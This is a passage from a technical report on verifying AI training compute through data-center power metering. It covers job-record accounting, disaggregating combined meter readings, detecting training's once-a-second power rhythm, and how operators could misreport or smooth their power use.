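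Vamja and colleagues found a partial test. If one job stays the same while its neighbor starts or stops, the first job's estimated power should stay the same too. The estimate often jumped when the neighbor started if the model was trained on whole-GPU data, but it changed very little if the model was trained on readings from each partition.

Sharing a GPU mainly helps jobs too small to fill one. A large training run normally uses whole GPUs, so this uncertainty affects the other load much more than it affects the run.

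Job records can also miss shared inference services. In Trieste, many users query the same models, which run under Kubernetes, a separate system from Slurm, so adding up only the Slurm jobs would leave out this service. Pasianotto and colleagues also published the service's usage log, which gives the time, model and number of tokens for each query.

### Compute accounting

The same approach works with computation instead of energy. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way for a data center to show that it did not carry out a prohibited training run. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspector verifies as many entries as possible, adds up the verified uses, and compares the sum with the chips' total capacity. If too little capacity remains for a prohibited run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out, even if some chip-hours are unexplained.

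For example, 20,000 H100s provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the inspector verifies that 95% of them went to permitted work, 2.16 million remain. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, those chip-hours allow at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too few for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. But 8-bit numbers would about double the speed and raise the limit to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the run. To rule it out, the inspector would have to verify more of the work or show that the chips had not used the faster format.

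An inspector could verify a registry entry by repeating parts of the job. The operator would supply saved checkpoints, the training data, the settings and the random seed, and a data center that both sides trust would rerun short segments and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this method needed one to five years of development. One obstacle is that the operator would have to hand over some of its most sensitive information.

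Even a genuine job record entry can understate the work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although its chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The declared figure therefore omits a third of the executed operations. A dishonest operator could blame recomputation for such a gap while using that capacity for something else.

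Energy readings would include the extra work but would not show its purpose. The size of the gap gives some indication of the purpose, because recomputing the whole forward pass adds only a third more work. An operator claiming 50% more would have to explain what else the chips repeated.

### When the operator writes the records

The main objection to both kinds of accounting is that the operator controls the evidence. It runs the scheduler, stores the logs and usually owns the sensors inside the servers. An operator that wanted to hide a training run could delete the job from the records, along with the readings from the machines that ran it.

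Falsifying the job records is much harder when someone else owns the meter. If the operator deletes job A from the records in the example, the sum falls to 433 kWh and the remainder grows to 1,267 kWh. Inventing jobs to fill the gap helps only if their power readings are plausible and their machines exist. A sum well above the meter reading would also reveal a problem.

Such a comparison can also catch honest mistakes. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) examines a site listed at 180 kW whose IT equipment uses about 54.5 kW. If the site actually drew 180 kW, its PUE would be about 3.3, which is implausibly high. The paper infers that 180 kW is the design capacity of the power distribution system, and that the site probably draws about 68 kW.

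The larger the remainder an inspector accepts, the more an operator can hide. At the 50 MW facility, a remainder of just over 10% could hide a complete training run at the EU's threshold. A percentage tolerance that seems strict for a small cluster could therefore be too loose for a large one.

Relabeling a job doesn't change the remainder, so comparing the job records with the meter reading can't detect it. If the operator records job A as two jobs on three servers each and calls one of them inference, the sum is still 1,585 kWh, but the largest training job appears to have used 576 kWh, half of what job A really used.

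An honest operator can also get the division wrong. Gay and colleagues estimated the wattmeter readings by multiplying the GPU and CPU energy by a constant, with an average error of 16%. With their figures, a constant of about 3.7 gives the correct total, but it overestimates the energy of completed jobs by 24% and underestimates that of jobs that ran out of time by 20%. These errors cancel, so the remainder is zero. *GreenPipe* (2026), which divides a machine's power among separate programs, acknowledges the same limit. Its external meter measures only the whole machine, so it can't confirm the shares.

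More detailed metering reduces the room for such errors. If each group of racks has its own meter, the records have to match every reading, so the operator can't attribute one job's energy to a job in another group without creating a mismatch. Minute-by-minute readings add another check, because the power drawn by the right machines has to change when a recorded job starts or stops. But if two jobs ran behind the same meter for the same hours, the inspector would have to examine their code or repeat part of their work to tell which one was training.

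## Can one job's power be recovered from a combined reading?

An inspector may have a meter's readings for every minute of a training run, but no trustworthy power readings for the separate jobs behind that meter. Estimating the power of separate loads from a reading of their sum is called disaggregation. Engineers have worked on it since the early 1980s, mainly to learn which appliances use the electricity in a house, and researchers have since tried it on servers.

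### Why one sum fits many answers

Let P(t) be the meter reading at time t, and pᵢ(t) the power of load i at that time. Then

P(t) = Σ pᵢ(t)

The inspector knows the combined power P(t) and wants each job's power pᵢ(t). Suppose a meter on IT equipment shared by two jobs reads a steady 20 MW for 90 days. The jobs could have drawn 12 MW and 8 MW, 10 MW each, or 19 MW and 1 MW, and the readings would be identical. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the larger job would have performed 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first case, and each job would have performed 2.3 × 10²⁵ in the second. More readings don't help, because each adds one equation and two unknowns.

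Better software can't remove this ambiguity. Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, derived an upper limit on how often any algorithm can tell two scenarios apart from a combined reading. The best possible method works out how probable the observed readings would be under each scenario, takes into account how likely each scenario was beforehand, and picks the more probable one. If the two scenarios are equally likely beforehand and the noise follows a normal distribution, their result simplifies to

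Best success rate = Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the readings that the two scenarios predict, relative to the noise. If the predictions differ by a constant D over n independent readings, and the noise has a standard deviation of s, then d = D√n/s. The 12 + 8 and 10 + 10 splits predict the same readings, so d is zero and the best success rate is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

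The formula also shows when a combined reading is useful. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a 1 MW job is running, and the other load varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 2 MW. With a single reading, the inspector can be right at most 60% of the time, but 100 independent readings raise that limit to 99%. This works only because the inspector already knows the average of the other load. In general, an inspector needs some information besides the combined reading, such as when the job started and stopped, how many machines it held, or a pattern that its power follows.

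### Steps in a household's power

The earliest method relied on appliances switching on and off. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, George Hart's 1992 survey article, describes a device that detects sudden steps in a home's total load. If a refrigerator draws 250 W, a rise of 250 W suggests it has switched on, and a fall of the same size suggests it has switched off. Multiplying 250 W by the time between the two steps gives the energy the refrigerator used.

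Two appliances may draw the same power, so the device also measures reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and equipment such as motors without doing useful work. Hart's refrigerator draws 200 volt-amperes reactive, which helps distinguish it from a 250 W lamp. Hart later extended the method to appliances with several settings, such as a washing machine that fills, spins and pumps. Dimmers and variable-speed tools remained difficult because their power can change gradually rather than in steps.

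*Instrumentation for High Performance Nonintrusive Electrical Load Monitoring* explains that the method works less well in commercial and industrial buildings, where different loads can draw similar steady power and some switch very often. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *NIPD*, identified further problems in data centers. Servers rarely switch off, and many have exactly the same power rating, so a step of a given size could come from any of hundreds of machines. A server's power also varies continuously with its workload instead of simply switching on and off.

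A large training run avoids some of these difficulties. It uses so many machines that starting or stopping it can produce a much larger step in the combined reading than any ordinary job does, and the developer's records may show exactly when it started or stopped.

### Estimating a run's power when it halts

Suppose the meter on the IT equipment reads 20 MW, a training run halts, and the reading falls to 8 MW. If nothing else changed, the run must have drawn at least 12 MW. It may have drawn more, because its machines may still be switched on. If the halted machines still draw 2 MW, the run's power was 14 MW. In general,

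Run's power = fall in the reading + power its machines still draw + rise in the other load

| What happened when the run halted | Run's power before the halt |
|---|---|
| Its machines switched off and nothing else changed | 12 MW |
| Its machines still draw 2 MW and nothing else changed | 14 MW |
| Its machines still draw 2 MW and the other load rose by 1 MW | 15 MW |
| Its machines still draw 2 MW and the other load fell by 3 MW | 11 MW |

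In the last case, the run drew less than the supposed minimum of 12 MW, because another job went quiet at the same moment.

An inspector who can't measure what the halted machines still draw can estimate it from the hardware. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 1.86 kW at idle and 7.92 kW in training, so about 23% of its power would remain after a halt. If every server in the run behaved like that one, a 12 MW drop would mean the run had been drawing 12 ÷ 0.765, or about 15.7 MW. The run's power could be higher if the job had stalled rather than ended, because a GPU with a program loaded draws more than an empty one.

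A run that drew a steady 12 MW for 90 days would have used 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that drew 14 MW would have used 3.3 × 10²⁵. Both are well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Without the step, the lower bound would have been zero. But the step shows the run's power only just before it halted, so the inspector needs a reason to think the run drew about the same amount in other weeks.

On a facility meter, part of the fall comes from the cooling plant, which has less heat to remove. If each megawatt of IT load adds 0.12 MW of variable overhead, as in the earlier two-tenant example, a 12 MW fall corresponds to about 10.7 MW of IT power. Chillers may take a while to respond, so a reading taken one minute after the halt could differ from one taken half an hour later.

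Long runs stop often, so the inspector can measure the step more than once. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, a job on 1,000 servers would stop about every 3.7 hours. If changes in the other load were random, with a standard deviation of 2 MW at each stop, averaging over 25 stops would reduce the error to about 0.4 MW.

Averaging can't correct an error that is always in the same direction. In the simulations by Majumder and colleagues, queued jobs started whenever GPUs became free. At a site that worked this way, the other load would rise after every halt, and the average step would be too small no matter how many stops the inspector included. The error would be smaller if the developer kept the run's machines reserved while staff restarted it.

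An inspector could also ask the operator to pause the run at a time the inspector chooses. A ten-minute pause takes less than 0.01% of a 90-day run. The staff could tell the inspector which machines had halted, and a meter on those circuits could measure what they still drew. However, an operator that wanted the run to look small could start other work during the pause. An extra 3 MW of such work would make the run look 3 MW smaller, so the inspector would need to check that the rest of the site's power draw had not changed.

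### How often does nothing else change?

Data from a research cluster suggest that the condition often fails. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, studied TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs. To test methods of forecasting the cluster's load, they combined the power readings of every GPU that had a job with the scheduler's records for March to September 2021.

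Changes in the number of allocated GPUs explained only 31% of the variance in power changes over five minutes. Yao and colleagues attribute the rest to power changes within running jobs. If each allocated GPU had drawn constant power, changes in the number of GPUs would have explained nearly all of the variance.

A rough calculation shows why the share is so low. The GPUs drew 31.2 kW on average, and about 250 of them were allocated to jobs in a typical week before mid-May and about 350 afterwards. Yao and colleagues assumed that each GPU without a job drew 40 W. With 300 GPUs allocated, that leaves about 85 W for each one, about 45 W more than an unused GPU. Vamja and colleagues measured in a stress test that a V100 can draw up to 250 W. An allocated GPU that goes from idle to heavy load can therefore change the total by far more than the average GPU adds when it is allocated.

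A fall in power may have nothing to do with a job ending, so an inspector who looks for steps in the power reading without knowing the stop times would count many false ones. Even if the inspector knows the stop times, other jobs add noise to the size of each step. The part of the power changes that the number of GPUs didn't explain had a standard deviation 83% as large as that of all the changes (the square root of 0.69), so it would easily hide the drop from a small job stopping.

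These fluctuations also tend to last across several readings. For the best forecasting method that Yao and colleagues tested, errors at consecutive five-minute steps had a correlation of 0.84. If the other load in the 1 MW example fluctuated the same way, 100 readings would provide only as much information as about ten independent ones, and the highest possible success rate would fall from 99% to about 78%. More frequent readings would help little, because neighboring readings would contain mostly the same fluctuation.

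A big training run should be easier to detect than the jobs on TX-Gaia. That cluster ran many research jobs on a small number of older GPUs, and its largest five-minute change in load was 28.3 kW, nearly as much as its average load. The 31% is an average over all intervals, including those in which no important job started or stopped. When a run that takes 12 of a site's 20 MW halts, small fluctuations in dozens of other jobs will partly cancel and can't hide the drop. They can still change its measured size, and a second large job could hide the drop by resuming at about the same time or exaggerate it by pausing.

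The result also weakens the assumption that a job draws the same power from start to finish. Jobs longer than a day used 70% of the GPU-hours on TX-Gaia, so much of the variation may have come from long jobs. An inspector would do better to use stops spread over the whole run than to extrapolate from the final one.

### Regression on machine counts

Job records can also show how many machines each type of work used at every moment. An inspector can then use all the readings, instead of only those around a stop, and estimate the power per machine by regression:

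P(t) = b + a₁n₁(t) + a₂n₂(t) + e(t)

Here n₁ is the number of servers in the training run, n₂ is the number used for inference, and a₁ and a₂ are the average power per server in each group. The constant b covers equipment whose power doesn't change, and e is the error. The usual way to estimate b, a₁ and a₂ is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose three readings contain no error, and that servers without work are switched off:

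| Training servers | Inference servers | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 11 MW |
| 1,000 | 600 | 12 MW |
| 500 | 600 | 8 MW |

Between the first and second readings, 200 more inference servers add 1 MW, or 5 kW each. Between the second and third, 500 fewer training servers remove 4 MW, or 8 kW each. The constant is therefore 1 MW, and the run drew 8 MW when it used 1,000 servers. If unused servers stayed on, each per-server figure would include only the increase above idle power, and the inspector would have to add the idle power back, as with the stop-step estimate.

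The method fails when the two numbers rise and fall together. Suppose the site always has half as many inference servers as training servers:

| Training servers | Inference servers | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 11.5 MW |
| 800 | 400 | 9.4 MW |
| 600 | 300 | 7.3 MW |

There is now always one inference server for every two training servers, so each training server and its share of an inference server add 10.5 kW to the reading. The true values, 8 kW per training server and 5 kW per inference server, fit that total, but so do 6 kW and 9 kW, or 10 kW and 1 kW. With 1,000 training servers, the run could have drawn 6, 8 or 10 MW, and even a year of such readings would not let the inspector tell which.

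In practice, the numbers of machines running different loads seldom move in exact proportion, but a close correlation makes the loads almost as hard to separate. With two such loads, the standard error of each estimate is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the numbers were uncorrelated, where r is their correlation. The error is about three times as large at a correlation of 0.95 and about seven times as large at 0.99.

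The same problem arises when the numbers of training and inference servers move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,500 servers are always busy and the operator moves them between training, which draws 8 kW per server, and inference, which draws 5 kW. Each server that moves to training raises the reading by 3 kW, so the regression can find that difference but not either value. A site that fills gaps in inference with queued jobs, like the one Majumder and colleagues simulated, would come close to this case.

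A long training run's power may not vary. If the run uses the same 1,000 servers for 90 days, its 8 MW becomes part of the constant b, together with storage, switches and anything else that draws steady power. An analyst can then separate the run from the rest only by the changes in the reading when it starts, stops or changes size.

### A test on 326 machines

Tang and colleagues ran into this problem with constant loads when they used regression in a working data center with 326 machines, 306 of them ordinary CPU servers. They read the total power from the UPS every two seconds and recorded each server's processor and memory use, disk traffic and network traffic every second. They added up each of these measurements over all servers of the same type, then used regression to find how much power each kind of activity added.

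Tang and colleagues could not find the idle power of each server type from the combined reading, because the number of servers of each type stayed the same and their idle powers merged into a single constant. They therefore switched idle servers off and on in batches of five to 20, while the data center drew roughly 65 to 70 kW in total. They then fitted the resulting changes in total power to the number of servers in each batch. Machines that had to stay on needed other evidence, such as the manufacturer's specifications.

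The estimates for whole racks were off by 2.6% on average. Adding the square of processor use, and the product of processor and memory use, reduced the error to 2.2%. Tang and colleagues couldn't meter the servers individually, so they compared the single-server estimates with reference values for idle and full power. The average error was 9.6% at idle and 7.5% at full load. It fell to about 6% when they started from the total of one rack instead of the whole data center.

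The server estimates were slightly too high because the regression assigned cable losses and network switch power to the servers. An inspector who added up the estimates for a run's machines would include part of that shared load.

An AI cluster would be harder in some respects. The servers Tang and colleagues used had no GPUs, and the researchers ran a range of test programs to put them through many states. A developer would not interrupt a training run to run such programs. The activity figures in that study also came from the servers themselves, so a dishonest operator could alter them, just as it could alter its job records.

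Power and scheduler records need careful matching even when nobody has falsified them. On TX-Gaia, the power readings used local time and the scheduler used universal time, so the two differed by five hours until mid-March and by four hours afterwards. A regression that didn't correct for this would have compared the power of one set of jobs with the machine counts of another. The counts also have to cover running jobs rather than submitted ones. In the simulation by Majumder and colleagues, power varied almost linearly with the number of GPUs in use, but changes in the number of submitted jobs had little relation to changes in the number running.

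### Using the shape of each load

Without machine counts, an inspector can look for typical shapes in the power curve. *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand* (2025) describes household methods that represent each appliance as a weighted combination of standard curves and choose the weights that best reproduce the total. Some learn the curves from separately metered appliances. According to the same paper, this research has concentrated on single buildings and mostly hasn't explored larger parts of the grid.

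The daily pattern of inference is one such shape. Training looks fairly constant by comparison in hourly data, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's effects on power systems. Suppose a site's IT load ranges from 15 MW at night to 21 MW during the day. If all of the variation comes from inference, a steady training run can't have drawn more than 15 MW, because the total load fell to that level at night.

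Estimating the run's power also requires knowing how far inference power falls at night. If it falls to half its daytime level, inference draws 12 MW by day and 6 MW at night, leaving 9 MW of constant load. If it falls to a quarter, inference draws 8 MW by day and 2 MW at night, leaving 13 MW. An inspector might get this ratio from the service's query records. The constant load would still include idle machines and storage as well as the run, and queued jobs that start at night would hide part of the daily pattern.

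Power supplies produce a much more distinctive signal. Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues measured electrical noise on the supply line with a single voltage sensor (*Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, 2023). A circuit in each server's power supply switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second to smooth the current. Small manufacturing differences give each supply a slightly different frequency, and the strength of the noise changes with the server's power. In a five-day test with ten servers, the average error in the power estimates was less than about 7%.

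Sen Gupta and colleagues designed the method for colocation buildings, where a landlord has no access to its tenants' racks. An inspector without access could use it too, or use it as an independent check on a server's own power sensor. But transformers and the separation between the phases of a three-phase supply block the signal, so a large site would need many sensors. The method also can't tell apart servers that share a power supply, and it doesn't work in buildings that distribute direct current. It identifies servers, not jobs, so the inspector would still have to find out which servers the run had used.

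### A neural network for jobs on a shared server

*WattScope* (2023) went further and tried to separate the power used by each job on a single server. It adapts a method for buildings in which a neural network learns to estimate one load from the total. The network trains on examples that pair combined power with the correct power of each job, then makes its estimates from combined power alone. The tests used records of real workloads from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from Google, with one value every five minutes.

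The errors were often below about 10%, but a network trained on labeled examples may have learned each job's usual power level. An inspector with such examples might not need the network, because multiplying a job's mean power by its running time gives its energy. For a secret or mislabeled training run, an inspector would either have no such examples or have to trust the operator's.

In most of the tests, the power values treated as correct answers were themselves estimates. *WattScope* calculated each job's power from its processor and memory use, because the Azure and Google records contained no power measurements for separate jobs. The reported errors therefore show how well the network reproduced a power model. Dividing a machine's baseline power among its jobs also required a policy choice, as it does for shared cooling.

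Even measuring each job alone may give the wrong answer for jobs that share a GPU, because their combined power can be lower than the sum of what each draws alone. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) compared running seven copies of a program at once on separate partitions of a GPU with running them one after another. Running them together used 63% as much energy on average. Programs with heavy computation sometimes reached the GPU's power limit and slowed down, but only when other copies were running. A power pattern learned from a job running alone may therefore not match the same job's pattern on a shared GPU.

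Large training runs seldom share GPUs, but *WattScope* tested ordinary server jobs, not GPU training, so its results can't show how well the method would work for training runs. Readings every five minutes would also average out the rise and fall in power that synchronous training produces about once a second.

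## Can a power trace show that training is running among other loads?

In synchronous training, thousands of GPUs work through each step together, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. An inspector with a meter fast enough to record this pattern could tell that training is running, even if other loads share the supply.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each training iteration, every GPU processes its own part of a batch of data and calculates gradients, numbers that indicate how each parameter should change. The GPUs then exchange and combine their gradients, because every copy of the model has to make the same adjustment before the next iteration can start. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while computing.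 During the exchange, its arithmetic units have little to do, and its power can fall almost to the idle level.

This cycle typically repeats once a second (1 Hz), but the rate, called the iteration cadence, depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. In the production trace that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) cites measured cycles of two to six seconds. Developers try to send gradients while computation continues, which saves time and makes the drop in power shallower.

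Inference also proceeds in steps, since a language model generates one token at a time for a batch of users. However, the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work keeps changing. New prompts add short bursts of power at unpredictable times, and separate servers don't synchronize their steps. The power therefore fluctuates at many frequencies rather than at a single one. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training.

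### Why the ripple stands out

The regular rise and fall of a run's power, or ripple, is easier to see in a large total than random fluctuations are. Suppose each GPU's power fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of s. For N GPUs,

Fluctuation of the total = N × s, if the GPUs move in step

Fluctuation of the total = √N × s, if they fluctuate independently

The second result follows because the variances of independent quantities add, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With 10,000 GPUs and an s of 100 W, the total fluctuates by 1 MW if the GPUs' power draws rise and fall together, but by only 10 kW if they are independent. If each GPU draws 500 W on average, these fluctuations are 20% and 0.2% of the total.

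According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, conventional data center workloads run out of step with one another, whereas a training cluster's total power follows the same pattern as a single machine's, on a larger scale. A modest, regular power swing on each server can therefore account for most of the fast fluctuations in a whole building's power.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

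Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector for this rhythm in their October 2026 study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using only simulated facility data. One dominant load accounted for 90% of the peak power, four small training jobs shared 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs shared the other 5%. The dominant load was a training run in some simulations and inference in the others. The eight small jobs were present in both cases, so their weaker rhythms could have interfered with detection.

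The simulated training power came from a model in Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. The power cycle repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by an average of 30% for the rest of the cycle.

Kimpson and colleagues added a gradual drift to the iteration rate, because iterations in a real run don't all take the same time. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for a strong peak at one frequency loses the signal when the iteration rate changes.

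Their detector follows the rhythm in four steps:

1. Cut a five-minute power trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. For each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that piece and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is high where one frequency stands out.
4. Choose one frequency for each piece so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

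Score = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

Each move to a neighboring frequency subtracts one point from the path's score, so the path follows a strong rhythm that drifts slowly but gains little from jumping between random peaks. Suppose the trace has three pieces, and the rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median, which gives an L of 3. The rhythm stays at one frequency for two pieces and moves up one step in the third. A path that follows it scores (9 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2.7. A path that stays at the first frequency, where the strength in the third piece is only the median, scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best path without trying every combination.

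The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of simulated traces without a dominant training run would exceed it. At that setting, the detector found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation), 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A conventional test for a fixed peak found 98% of runs without drift, 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A drift of 1.5 Hz is extreme, since it is as large as the fastest cadence in the model.

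A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. An inspector therefore shouldn't act on a single alarm. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the windows into one test that accumulates evidence over time, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They simulated operators' attempts to hide a run as well, and most failed or would have made training much more expensive.

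The detector also found every run when the dominant run accounted for as little as 20% of peak power. This is less reassuring for a shared building than it seems, because the eight smaller jobs' share rose as the dominant run's fell. Those jobs have rhythms of their own, so the detector may have responded to one of them.

### The meter this requires

In the simulations, the detector needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each one over half a second or less. An average over a full cycle includes both the high and the low phase, so the rhythm disappears. For a smooth oscillation of frequency f and an averaging time of τ seconds, the fraction of the ripple that remains is

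sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

Averaging a 1 Hz ripple over half a second leaves 64% of it, and averaging over a full second removes it. With one-second averaging, the detection rate fell to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. It didn't fall to zero because the simulated runs had a range of cadences.

Taking one reading a second had nearly the same effect, with a detection rate of 33%. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a frequency correctly. At two readings a second, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears at 0.7 Hz, where the detector can still find it. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

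Existing monitoring is often slower than this. At the 150 MW Meta data center that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the system that monitors electrical equipment reads even critical devices at most once every three seconds. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. An inspector would therefore probably have to install a faster meter and could not look for the rhythm in old billing data.

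### What the simulation leaves uncertain

Ko and Zhu based their figures on published measurements and studies of GPU behavior, but they note that measurements of the newest data centers are not public. The inference model has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from the way serving software schedules requests and chose the size of the fluctuations themselves. If real inference is more regular than the model, the false-alarm rate will exceed 1%. They suggest setting the threshold with power traces recorded at the facility when no training was running.

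A search that starts at 0.3 Hz also misses any cycle longer than about 3.3 seconds, including some of the two-to-six-second cycles that Le Roux Tardif cites. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) used a published training trace whose largest dips came about every 22 seconds, or 0.045 Hz. A detector could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces of the trace, but the detection rates reported for the 0.3 Hz search don't cover runs with such slow cycles.

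Training also doesn't always produce a rhythm in this range. In reinforcement learning, most of the power can go to generating answers, as it did for Olmo 3, and that work resembles inference. A detector might therefore recognize the first months of a run but miss a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the method on real training across many GPUs but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone does, the 96% result applies only to a simulated facility and is not an estimate of how often an inspector would succeed at a real one.

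### Measurements on single GPUs

Three other studies from 2026 used real hardware, but they measured at the GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

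Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's parameters. This step is probably limited by how fast the GPU can move data through its memory, and it leaves a brief, quiet interval in the current.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used the GPU's built-in sensors to record nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified about 3% of the other work as training. Classifiers developed on one data center GPU usually exceeded 90% accuracy on another, but those developed on consumer GPUs often classified less than half of the data center cases correctly.

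*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or answering queries, then flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on a complete set of recordings. When the recordings covered only one stage of inference and left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. The test also used a tiny AI model, with 168 million parameters.

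We can infer little from these results about how accurate a facility meter would be, because it records a different part of the signal. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used doesn't register changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it could not measure a once-a-second ripple directly. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second can't capture anything faster than five cycles a second.

A single GPU also doesn't exchange gradients with others, so it lacks the pause that causes most of the ripple. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100 that drew about 370 W, the cadence changed its power by only about 0.4%, whereas the facility model assumes a 30% drop. Scaling up the single-GPU measurement would therefore greatly underestimate a large run's ripple. The fine detail that the current probe records would also be hidden by the power draw of thousands of other machines.

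If an inspector could use measurements on individual GPUs to tell which ones in a random sample behind a meter were training, the fraction in training would be a rough estimate of training's share of the machines. But with an error rate of 3%, a site with no training would appear to have 3% of its GPUs in training. The inspector would also need physical access or trustworthy sensor readings, and would still not know whether the GPUs belonged to one run or several.

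### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector finds a regular rhythm in power, whatever causes it. To see which other loads would be mistaken for training, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five that don't train a model:

| Simulated load | Why it resembles training |
|---|---|
| A training program that discards every update | It does the same work but leaves the model unchanged |
| A program that only calculates gradients | It repeats most of the training cycle |
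| A repeating calculation unrelated to AI | It alternates between high and low power at a similar rate |
| A power controller that keeps overcorrecting | It raises and lowers the power regularly |
| Inference requests that arrive at regular intervals | They make the servers' load rise and fall together |

Three classifiers combined the detector's score or the shape of the power curve with other features. They flagged each of the five in at least 97% of traces and separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. These tests metered only one load at a time, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate in a shared building.

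If two loads produce the same power curve, no analysis of the curve alone, however detailed, can distinguish them. An inspector would need other evidence, such as job records or an examination of the program.

Some of these false positives could occur in ordinary operation. On the A100, the card's power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The controllers of many cards should be out of step, so their combined rhythm would grow only with the square root of the number of cards and would probably fade into the total load of a large building. Bulk inference is more of a concern, because servers that repeatedly process large batches together may produce a cycle like that of training. An inspector could keep a list of a site's known rhythms, but making one would require access to the equipment.

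The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to sites whose other work resembles the simulated inference. At a site that runs regular batch jobs, the detector could raise an alarm in nearly every window. If an operator is allowed to do small training runs, an alarm could also correctly detect training without being evidence of a large run.

### Power smoothing for the grid

Data center operators have their own reason to remove the rhythm from training's power draw, because it could destabilize the grid. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which repeated power swings can build into large oscillations, and some of these frequencies are close to the rate at which training's power draw rises and falls. Choukse and colleagues describe a January 2019 incident in which a faulty generating unit in Florida swung by about 200 MW and set off oscillations that stopped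 only after the unit was disconnected. The largest training jobs could produce bigger swings than that unit did.

*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has raised concerns about AI workloads. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and the grid operator PJM sent separate proposals on computational loads to the federal energy regulator in November 2026. Power smoothing will probably become more common if grid rules limit fast swings.

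Giving GPUs extra work during pauses in training can smooth out the pulses in power use. Ardestani and colleagues ran small dummy calculations alongside training on a large Meta cluster, which removed the training pulses from the power curve and slowed the training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that detects a pause within a few milliseconds and fills it with short calculations.

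Newer GPUs can also hold their power above a minimum, which the operator of an Nvidia GB200 can set at up to 90% of the rated maximum. Choukse and colleagues simulated that setting with a real training trace and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%. Training would then perform about 9.5% fewer required operations per joule, so an inspector who used a conversion rate measured without smoothing would overestimate the size of the run.

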